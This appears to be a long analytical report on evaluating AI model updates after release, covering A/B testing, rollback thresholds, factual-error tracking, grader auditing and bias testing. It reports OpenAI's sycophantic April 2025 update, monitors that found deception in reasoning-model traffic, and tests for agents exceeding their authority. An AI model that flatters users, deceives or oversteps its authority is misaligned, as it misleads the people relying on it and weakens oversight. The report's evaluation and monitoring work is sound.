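A larger test makes the provider more certain about which version people prefer, but not about whether the answers are good for them. Suppose people prefer the new, flattering version in 52% of side-by-side comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the result is 1.3 standard errors from an even split and could easily be chance. With 100,000, it is 12.6 standard errors away, and the provider can be almost certain that people prefer the new version.

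For its April 2025 update, OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then checked, among other things, whether it got more of them. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked as designed, but was weak evidence that the design was sound. Usage patterns are similarly weak evidence, because people may well spend more time with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

People also rate an answer seconds after reading it. Someone whom ChatGPT has encouraged to quit a job or stop speaking to a relative can't yet know how that will turn out. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with users who have grown dependent on the chatbot and are satisfied with it, or who never discover that an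 answer was false.

A provider can measure the fault directly by running a grader over conversations from both groups and counting the answers that confirm a user's mistake, whatever rating the user gave. The experiment keeps its main strengths, random assignment and real behaviour, and no longer depends on users to recognise the problem.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI listed its planned changes on May 2, 2025. Later documents allow a partial check:

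| Promise | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | Partly kept. By September 2026, alignment tests could block the use of GPT-6 Astra even inside OpenAI, but they mainly concern agents that exceed their authority |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Kept at first. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 included such a test, but the August 2026 card gives no score |
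| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Unclear. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is similar, but it was for a new family of models |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't check this |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Kept |
| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept, for instance with the 2026 tests for teenage users |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Mostly kept |

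The clearest improvement is in testing. OpenAI added the mental health and emotional reliance tests from its October 2025 update to its standard safety review. By March 2026, it was also using simulated users that hold long conversations with the model and respond to what it writes. These tests can find faults that develop over many turns.

The A/B tests changed as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports how often the new models responded badly to people in sensitive situations during live experiments. This kind of direct count was missing in April.

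OpenAI gave a good example of communicating updates in February 2026, when it announced one to GPT-5.2 Instant even though Altman described it as "Not a huge change" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). Readers may still need to look in more than one place to learn about an update. OpenAI lists a safety addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026, but the general ChatGPT release notes for that day announce only larger usage allowances. Known limitations, such as categories in which a new version did worse, tend to appear in the system cards, not in the notes ordinary users would read.

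### When live and offline results disagree

Measurements of faults in live conversations didn't always match the offline tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance but better in the live experiment, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both, though its live result was uncertain.

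OpenAI gave two reasons to expect such differences. The offline conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from past models, which may lead the new model to give similar answers. In live conversations, bad answers are so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that the estimates have "wide error bars".

A live test that finds no increase may therefore have been too small to detect one, and this became important in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, reported that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, both on the standard test and in simulated conversations. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses in live experiments, so it released the model and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and live results differed. The May card for GPT-5.5 Instant repeated the promise in almost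 the same words, although the offline declines that time were not significant.

The largest published discrepancy came with the August 2026 update. These are the scores from OpenAI for the simulated conversations:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
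| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% with the June version to 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI called this increase statistically significant and described Sol as otherwise largely comparable. Luna's score fell almost as far, but OpenAI didn't comment on that model, the new default for free users. All six of the new models' scores were below the June version's. The score counts individual replies, so the share of conversations with at least one bad reply must be at least as high as the share of bad replies, and is probably much higher.

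OpenAI again saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in its live experiments. It released both models and promised, for the third time that year, to monitor them and investigate the disparity. Neither the May card nor the August card reports what OpenAI found in the investigation it promised in March.

### Was the August release justified?

There is a reasonable case for the decision. The 9.9% comes from a deliberately hard test with adversarial simulated users, so it isn't the rate in ordinary use. Sol also scored higher than any version before June. On the standard self-harm test, which uses fixed conversations, Sol and the June version scored practically the same.

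Holding the update back would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI found that Sol gave far fewer answers with factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol also scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Many people ask ChatGPT about their health, and a wrong answer can hurt them too. A provider might never release a model if it rejected every one that did worse in any category.

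One argument against is that a later rollback can't help a person who dies after a bad answer, so a provider should want stronger evidence here than it would for gore or an irritating tone. The simulated conversations were also long, and a live sample may contain few long conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI published neither the size of the live experiment nor a confidence interval, so nobody outside the company can tell how large an increase the experiment could have missed.

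This was also uncomfortably similar to April 2025, when OpenAI likewise had a warning from before the release and a reassuring result from live users, and acted on the live result. The August experiment was much better because it counted bad responses instead of approval, but such a count still depends on which responses the provider counts as bad. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, objects that OpenAI's measures for these subjects record only whether a response violated its policy, when it matters more whether the response helped or harmed the person. A cold, correct answer would pass even if it made someone end the conversation.

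Instead of delaying Sol and Luna entirely, OpenAI could have released them for most purposes and kept the June version for conversations that showed signs of self-harm. In November 2025 it had said it could send sensitive conversations to safer models. This works only if the routing system recognises those conversations, and it would probably miss them most often when the signs emerge slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI described a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations and could help with this.

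The release may have been the right choice, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. OpenAI said it had observed no live increase. It would have been far more convincing if OpenAI had said the increase was below a specific limit.

### How many conversations a live test needs

A small experiment can reveal little about rare failures. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* gives OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. In an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group, that is about 150 people per group. Suppose the old version responds badly to 0.33% of them and the new one to 0.99%, the same tripling as in the simulated conversations but at a tenth of the rate. The expected counts would be about 0.5 bad cases with the old version and 1.5 with the new one, a difference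 too small to distinguish from chance.

Smaller changes need much larger samples. Let p₁ be the old version's rate of bad conversations and p₂ the new one's. The number of conversations needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5 to 6 bad conversations per 10,000,

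n = 7.84 × 0.0011 / 0.0001² ≈ 860,000

With 100,000 conversations in each group, the provider would have only about a 16% chance of detecting this rise. The rest of the time, it could truthfully report that it had seen no significant increase.

If an update raised the rate of bad conversations by one in 10,000, a provider with a billion conversations a week would have 100,000 more bad ones each week. A test with 860,000 conversations on the new version would cause about 86 extra bad ones. A larger A/B test exposes more people to a possible fault, but far fewer than if the provider missed the fault and released the version to everyone.

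Grading only the relevant conversations reduces the amount of grading, but the experiment still needs almost as many users as before. Suppose one conversation in 100 concerns self-harm and all the bad ones are among them. The rates of bad conversations within that group are then 5% and 6%, and the provider needs to grade only about 8,200 conversations per version. But it has to search through about 820,000 per version to find them.

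The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes ten conversations with a correlation of 0.1, the required number of conversations rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, to about 1.6 million per group. Providers should still assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise everyone would use a mixture of the two versions, and effects that build up over time, such as growing dependence, would be impossible to measure.

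A company the size of OpenAI can meet these requirements, since 1% of its weekly users is 10 million people. A small provider with 50,000 conversations a day would need more than a month to collect 860,000 in each group, even if half of its users had the new version. It would have to rely more on offline tests, and perhaps accept that it can detect only large changes in rare faults.

### Setting thresholds before the test

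In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide how to weigh good metrics against testers' unease after it had seen both. A provider with a finished model and a planned release date can easily find reasons to go ahead. It is safer to write down beforehand which results will stop the update and who can make exceptions.

The provider can decide whether to release the update more widely by using a non-inferiority test like the one for offline prompts. Suppose it will accept a rise of at most 1 bad conversation per 10,000. It grades 860,000 conversations from each group and finds 430 bad ones with the old version, which is 5 per 10,000. At the one-sided 5% level, the new version then passes with at most 466 bad conversations. With 467 or more, the provider can't rule out an unacceptable rise and has to collect more data or improve the model.

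If a provider combines users' approval ratings and safety results in one score, high enough ratings can offset any safety failure. The provider can avoid this by requiring every candidate to pass the safety thresholds first, and using approval only to choose among those that pass.

The rules should also cover cases where different kinds of evidence disagree. If offline tests show a significant decline on self-harm, a provider might delay the release until a live test has ruled out a decline as large as the agreed margin. Similarly, if two hands-on testers independently report that something feels wrong, the provider could hold the update until someone has written and run a test for it. A rule based on testers' reports may have been the only kind that could have stopped the April 2025 release, since OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy for which it could set a threshold.

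Rollback thresholds apply after the release, when the provider has much more data. Suppose it grades a million conversations a day and expects 500 bad ones, again 5 per 10,000. The daily count would typically vary by about 22 in either direction by chance. If the provider set off an alarm whenever the count exceeded the usual one-sided 5% limit, it would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks. It can keep that chance to 5% over 14 days by setting the daily false-alarm probability at 0.05/14, which gives a threshold of about 560 bad conversations. If the true rate has risen to 6 per 10,000, the expected count is 600, and the count has about a 95% chance of crossing the threshold on the first day.

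Monitoring after release can therefore be a safeguard, provided somebody has set the threshold and has the authority to act on it. But it detects faults by exposing all users to them, so it can't justify skipping a test that could have found the fault with fewer people. The daily count may also rise for reasons unrelated to the model, such as news of a celebrity's suicide. If the provider keeps a small random share of users on the old version for a few weeks, it can check whether the count has risen among them too.

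A provider can also plan both a quick response and a slower, more complete one. OpenAI's change to the system prompt in April 2025 took effect before the full rollback, but a new prompt only mitigates a fault trained into the weights. A sensible plan would use the prompt as a stopgap and start the rollback at the same time, unless the prompt brings the count back below the threshold.

### What a rollback costs

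A rollback removes an update's improvements along with its faults. OpenAI combines many adjustments in a single trained model, so it can't remove only the harmful one without retraining the model. When it rolled back an update in April 2025, users presumably also lost any improvements in memory and fresh data.

Withdrawing the August 2026 update would have been a harder choice. Going back to the June version would have cut the rate of bad replies in simulated self-harm conversations by two thirds. But it would also have roughly tripled the share of answers with factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, because the update had reduced that share by 68%. These figures show that the older version can't be assumed to be safer, but they come from different tests and don't describe ordinary use, so they aren't enough to determine which version would do less harm.

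Withdrawing an update can disrupt people who have adjusted to the new version. A business may have rewritten its prompts for it or built a product on something the old model couldn't do. A person in the middle of a long conversation may find that the chatbot's manner has suddenly changed, which could distress someone who relies on it emotionally. This disruption grows the longer the new version is in use. A provider should therefore monitor the update most closely in the first days, keep the old version ready to run, and tell developers how long both versions will be available.

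## Tracking factual accuracy after release

A provider can set a rollback threshold only for a fault that it can count in live conversations. False statements are among the hardest faults to count, because a grader can't recognise them from the wording and has to find out what is true. The error rate can also rise without a new version, for instance because people start asking harder questions or a search tool returns worse pages. To follow the rate over time, a provider can repeat these steps every week:

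1. Draw a random sample of production responses. Store the date, model version, topic and type of server with each one.
2. Have a language model list the checkable claims in each response.
3. Have a grader that can search the web mark each claim as true, false or unsure.
4. Have people check some of the grader's verdicts, including claims it marked as true.
5. Calculate the error rate, correct it for the grader's mistakes and for changes in usage, and plot it next to the earlier weeks.

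OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 describes the second and third steps for a test on public prompts. The reasoning model o3 listed the claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then looked them up online in batches of ten. These instances also received the original question and answer, because a claim like "he resigned in 1974" can't be checked on its own.

The provider needs a rule for "unsure" verdicts. If the grader marks 2% of claims as false and 5% as unsure, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, even if every definite verdict is right. An update that makes answers vaguer would move claims from "false" to "unsure" and could look like a gain in accuracy, so both rates are worth plotting.

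The grader should also judge each claim as of the day the model made it, since a correct answer about a price or an officeholder may be false two months later. A grader that uses web search will confirm the model's error if both rely on the same unreliable page.

For a related test on prompts typical of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people assess the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% to 12.9% of claims that the grader had marked as wrong, depending on the model, unless OpenAI deliberately audited difficult claims. The card doesn't include how OpenAI chose them.

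### Errors per claim and errors per response

The same test gives both common measures of factual error. These figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
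| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response, and on average one of them was wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 66% of its responses would have contained at least one. The chart shows a lower rate, 20.6%, partly because the response-level measure leaves out minor errors and probably also because errors cluster in a few responses.

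When the fast GPT-5 model replaced GPT-4o, the share of wrong claims fell by 26% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%. Answers also contained 13% fewer correct facts on average. Some of the 44% drop may therefore come from shorter answers, an effect described earlier for the August 2026 update. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for answer length, but its August 2026 card doesn't describe doing so for factual errors.

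The response rate is still useful because one wrong dose can spoil an otherwise correct answer about a medicine. A provider that publishes both measures should also report the average number of claims per response, so readers can see whether the model is simply making fewer claims.

### OpenAI's three prompt sets

In 2026 OpenAI tested its default ChatGPT models on three sets of difficult prompts:

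- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of the ChatGPT conversations that depend most on facts.
- **User-flagged failures:** conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model.
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A grader with web access looks for errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the user-flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts, according to OpenAI figures reported by Peters (2026).

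In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna, the model for free users, achieved a similar reduction only on the high-stakes prompts, with a reduction of about 30% on the other two sets. For Luna, OpenAI's announcement gave only the high-stakes result, 62% fewer responses with an error. About 30% is a better estimate for free users' questions about topics such as history or a new phone.

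The user-flagged set, like any set built from old failures, tends to favour a new model. It also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it would leave out a plausible false date that nobody questioned.

OpenAI warns in both the May and August cards that the rates do not reflect how common errors are in production. The sets are still useful after release because a provider can send the same prompts through the live service every week and compare the answers in pairs, as it would for two versions. If the grader and the web pages haven't changed, a clear decline must come from the service.

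### Published rates for ordinary use

Providers have published much less about errors in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports tests on prompts typical of ChatGPT. Aigazine took the figures with browsing from its charts, and Elite Content Marketer those without:

| Model | Wrong claims, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing on | The same, browsing off |
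|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing and worse with it. A provider that tested only without browsing would have recorded an improvement, while people using ChatGPT with browsing on, as it normally is, might have seen a decline.

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. Between August and December, its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The most likely explanation is a change in the test. For example, if the newer grader split answers into many more claims, the share of wrong claims could fall even as the share of responses with a major error rose. The settings may also have differed, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes a comparison at maximum reasoning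 effort, which most people don't use.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong on typical ChatGPT prompts, but only 0.7% to 1.0% on three public tests. Those tests ask for biographies and for descriptions of things and concepts, which are easy to look up.

In an A/B test on real conversations before release, monitors that read the models' reasoning found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic, against 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and sounding more certain than the reasoning justified, but not honest mistakes. In Williams and colleagues' data on GPT-5.2 in ordinary use, the five most similar categories add up to at most 0.6% of replies. Such figures evidently depend heavily on the grader and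 the definitions used.

Other companies use their own measures. According to MoneyOval's *What Makes Grok 4.1 Three Times More Accurate Than Its Predecessor*, xAI reported that its error rate on real-world information-seeking queries fell from 12.09% to 4.22% with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. This 65% reduction may well be real, but the 4.22% can't be compared with OpenAI's 4.5% because the companies chose different queries and graders. All these figures were also measured around a launch, so they can't show whether accuracy held up in the following months.

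### Setting an alarm

Suppose a provider checks 2,000 responses a week and normally finds a factual error in 5% of them. The standard error of the weekly rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

A control chart plots the weekly rate alongside a limit that the rate will rarely cross by chance. The limit is usually set three standard errors above the normal rate, which puts it at about 6.5% here. Chance alone will then give the provider a false alarm roughly once a decade.

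However, a small rise takes a long time to detect. If the true rate goes up to 6%, each week's figure has about a 19% chance of crossing the limit. The alarm then takes about five weeks on average, with a 12% chance of taking more than ten. In five weeks, a service that gives 100 million factual answers a week would give 5 million more faulty ones than before.

A cumulative-sum chart is quicker because it adds up small excesses instead of judging each week separately. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the provider subtracts the midpoint, 5.5%, from each week's rate and adds the result to a running total S, which can't go below zero:

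S = max(0, S from last week + this week's rate − 5.5)

It raises the alarm when S exceeds a limit, say 1.2 points. If the next three weeks have rates of 6.1%, 5.8% and 6.3%, S rises to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.7. The alarm comes in the third week, although no single week reached 6.5%.

With these settings, the chart takes about three weeks on average to detect a rise to 6% and gives about as few false alarms as the ordinary chart. Either chart would almost certainly detect a jump to 8% in the first week. The provider could also check 8,000 responses a week, which would lower the three-standard-error limit to 5.7% and give an 84% chance of detecting the rise to 6% in the first week, but grading would cost four times as much.

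### When people ask different questions

Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of casual answers and 10% of medical ones. If a tenth of the questions are medical, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Now the provider adds a feature for explaining health records, and the medical share doubles:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The error rate has risen by more than a quarter even though the model hasn't changed. To correct for this, the provider keeps the old mix of topics fixed and applies each topic's new error rate to it. Here the new rates are still 2% and 10%, so the corrected figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%, the same as before.

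Changed usage can also hide a regression. Suppose that the medical share later falls back from 20% to 10%, while an update raises error rates by a fifth, to 2.4% for casual answers and 12% for medical ones. The raw error rate drops from 3.6% to 3.36%, which looks like an improvement, but it would have risen to 4.3% if the medical share had stayed at 20%.

The provider should keep the raw rate because it describes what users received. If more people are asking medical questions, more people are getting wrong answers to them, and the provider may need to act even if no update caused the increase.

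For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a classifier to select prompts in five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current news. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims in each area were wrong. To make the correction, a provider needs error rates like these and the share of traffic in each area. It would also need both figures for health.

A random sample contains few responses on less common topics. If 10% of 2,000 sampled responses are medical, the medical error rate is estimated from 200 answers and has a standard error of about two percentage points. The provider can grade extra medical answers and still weight them by their actual share of responses when calculating the overall error rate. However, it can't fully correct for changes in the questions users ask within a topic. For example, interpreting a list of blood test results is harder than saying how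 long a cold lasts.

### When the grader is wrong

Graders miss some errors and flag some correct answers. Sensitivity is the share of faulty responses that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of correct responses that it passes. Suppose these are 90% and 97%, and 5% of responses really are faulty. The grader will flag

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%

of all responses. To get back to the true rate, the provider calculates

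true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0735 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 5%

Specificity matters most when errors are rare, because nearly all responses are then correct and each one could be wrongly flagged as an error. If the true specificity were 98%, the same measured rate of 7.35% would mean an error rate of 6.1%, and at 96% it would mean 3.9%.

Grader mistakes also make improvements look smaller. If an update halved the true error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the observed rate would fall by only 30%, from 7.35% to 5.2%. An improvement can also look larger than it is if the grader treats two versions differently, for instance by missing more errors when the new version writes more confidently. The provider should therefore audit the grader on each version, and on each topic if it has the resources.

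An audit needs separate samples of responses that the grader flagged and responses that it passed. In the example, people who check 300 flagged responses would find that about 61% are really faulty. In 1,000 passed ones, they would find only about five with an error. Weighting the two results by the size of each group gives

0.0735 × 61% + 0.9265 × 0.54% ≈ 5%

with a 95% interval from about 4.4% to 5.6%. Those five missed errors account for about half of the remaining uncertainty, which is why a provider that audits only the flagged answers learns too little. An overall agreement rate, such as OpenAI's 75%, can't replace these two numbers. If 5% of responses are faulty, a grader that passed everything would agree with the auditors 95% of the time.

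### Changes within one deployment

Even with these corrections, a rate may change considerably while the same model stays in service. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly fault rates varied within each GPT-5 deployment with how much they changed between deployments. For the typical category of fault, the rate varied more within a deployment than between successive models. But for the largest variations, above the 75th percentile, changing the model made more difference.

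The researchers note as a confound that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. Some of the variation within a deployment therefore came from updates as this report defines them. The researchers excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. None of their categories covered honest factual errors.

Chance may also explain part of the result. The study covered about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over seven and a half weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 would mean about 15 cases a week, give or take four. Two weeks could easily differ by a third even if nothing had changed.

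Still, the finding is a good reason not to compare the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one. Comparing several weeks on each side is safer, and leaving a random share of users on the old version is safest.

The 6.5% limit allows only for sampling error. If the true rate also varies around the 5% baseline by about half a percentage point from week to week, the measured rate will cross the limit about once a year instead of once a decade. A provider can avoid this by setting limits from several months of its own data, excluding weeks when it knows something went wrong.

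### How infrastructure faults degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a decline in quality that began without any new model. Three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped in August and early September:

- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a longer context, meaning more text in view at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company spread the load made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.
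- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious mistakes into code.
- **Wrong choice of words.** On the same day, a change to the way the system selects each token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The system could then drop the most probable token.

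Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It found that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random inconsistency. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load change.

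The misrouting would probably not have shown up in a weekly error rate either. Suppose responses from the wrong servers had errors 10% of the time instead of 5%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise to only 5.04%. Even if 16% of requests were affected for a full week, the rate would be 5.8%, still below the alarm limit in the earlier example. If the provider instead graded 1,000 responses from each type of server, the difference between 5% and 10% would be more than four standard errors.

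An average over all users can also hide very poor results for a few of them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once the system had sent a user's message to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's later messages there too. So a user who insisted that Claude had become much worse and another who saw no change could both have been right.

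Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters because a test on separate, correctly configured servers could not have found the misrouting.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

Outsiders can't sample a company's conversations, but they can put the same kind of question to a public chatbot month after month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has done so since 2024 in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. It selects ten false claims that are circulating online and puts each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its analysts then sort the 300 answers:

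| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of questions that chatbots answered falsely rose from 18% to 35%, but the share they answered correctly also rose because they had stopped declining to answer. Among only the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the 17-point increase could come from answering every question. NewsGuard attributes much of the rise to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent news but also leads them to unreliable sites, including some that propagandists set up for chatbots to find.

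Whether chatbots got better or worse between 2024 and 2025 depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns none, and a false answer loses c points, the total is 51 − 18c for 2024 and 65 − 35c for 2025. The totals are equal when c is about 0.8. If a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, the 2024 chatbots were better.

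The GPT-5 card shows the same trade-off on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and did not answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A provider that tracks factual errors should also track refusals, since an update can improve one while worsening the other.

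Every NewsGuard prompt concerns a known falsehood, and a third come from someone trying to spread it, so the figures don't estimate ordinary error rates. The results for single chatbots are also imprecise. In August 2025 ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of its answers (12 of 30), with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. That interval should be wider, because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims. The claims also change between audits, so a monthly change in one chatbot's score may only reflect how hard the new claims were.

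### Tests of voting information

Questions about how and where to vote are well suited to outside tests, because election offices publish the right answers and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

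Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so Copilot's October figure may already be out of date.

A similar dispute followed *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), from AI Democracy Projects and Proof News. Experts rated answers to questions that voters might ask, and a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model, Meta's Llama 2, invented a service for voting by text message in California. The testers had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Meta responded that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not something the public would ask about elections,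 but public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs did use it.

The two tests used different questions, models and standards of error, so the fall in errors from about 50% to 14% is not a reliable measure of how much chatbots improved. CyberScoop concluded in August 2026 that chatbots had got better at basic facts but were still far from reliable enough to be a voter's main source. To measure the change properly, a tester would have to keep the questions and marking the same, update the answer key when the law changes, and use the public product each time.

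Forum AI, an outside evaluator, had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four widely used chatbots on news and current events. According to Anchor Change, whose author is one of those experts, the faults Forum AI counted included a clear partisan lean and citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. A combined rate like that can rise while factual accuracy stays the same, so anyone tracking errors would need the separate counts, even with a sample this large.

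Testers may also get different answers than voters do. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) describes work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers thought it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, and were still developing statistical methods for their data. If answers depend on the user, a tester with one new account per chatbot could measure that account's error rate precisely but misjudge the rate for other users. Testers can reduce this risk by asking each question from several accounts with different locations and histories, and reporting how much the answers vary.

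## Tracking bias after release

Bias is harder to track than factual error because it rarely shows in a single answer. A grader that reads one conversation at a time can't detect whether a chatbot suggests nursing to women more often than to men who ask the same question.

The provider can't measure bias simply by sorting its live conversations by group, because it mostly doesn't know who its users are. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and names don't reliably indicate gender or ethnicity. Even with complete records, the comparison would mislead because groups ask about different things. For example, if women ask more questions about nursing, even a fair model will tell them more about it.

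People also disagree about what fair treatment is. Some would want a chatbot to recommend the same restaurants to everyone, while others would want it to guess their tastes. They disagree about which political views deserve equal space, so an evaluator has no agreed standard for scoring responses.

A name swap sends the same request under different names, so it at least doesn't require knowing who the users are, and it keeps the questions the same across names.

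### How a name-swap test works

Eloundou and colleagues built their test for ChatGPT in five steps:

1. Sample the opening messages of real conversations. Later messages are unsuitable because users wrote them in response to the original answers.
2. Choose first names that people associate with each group. The study used 30 names for gender, and 320 for combinations of gender with four racial or ethnic groups.
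3. Have the model answer each message under names from both groups, supplying the name as the product would. In ChatGPT it can come from the memory feature or from custom instructions, a profile that the user writes.
4. Show a grader both answers without saying who got which. Ask whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first to a woman and the second to a man, or the reverse, or neither. Then swap the order of the answers and ask again.
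5. Subtract the share of pairs that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it.

The subtraction is needed because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. A model that ignores names might suggest an education project half the time and an engineering project the other half. In a quarter of pairs, the woman would then get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse would happen. Counting only the first kind of pair would show a bias of 25%, but subtracting the second kind gives the correct result of zero.

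Hiding the names from the grader greatly affected its judgments. When the researchers revealed which group had received which answer, the grader labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did so after they swapped the groups.

### What the 2024 study found

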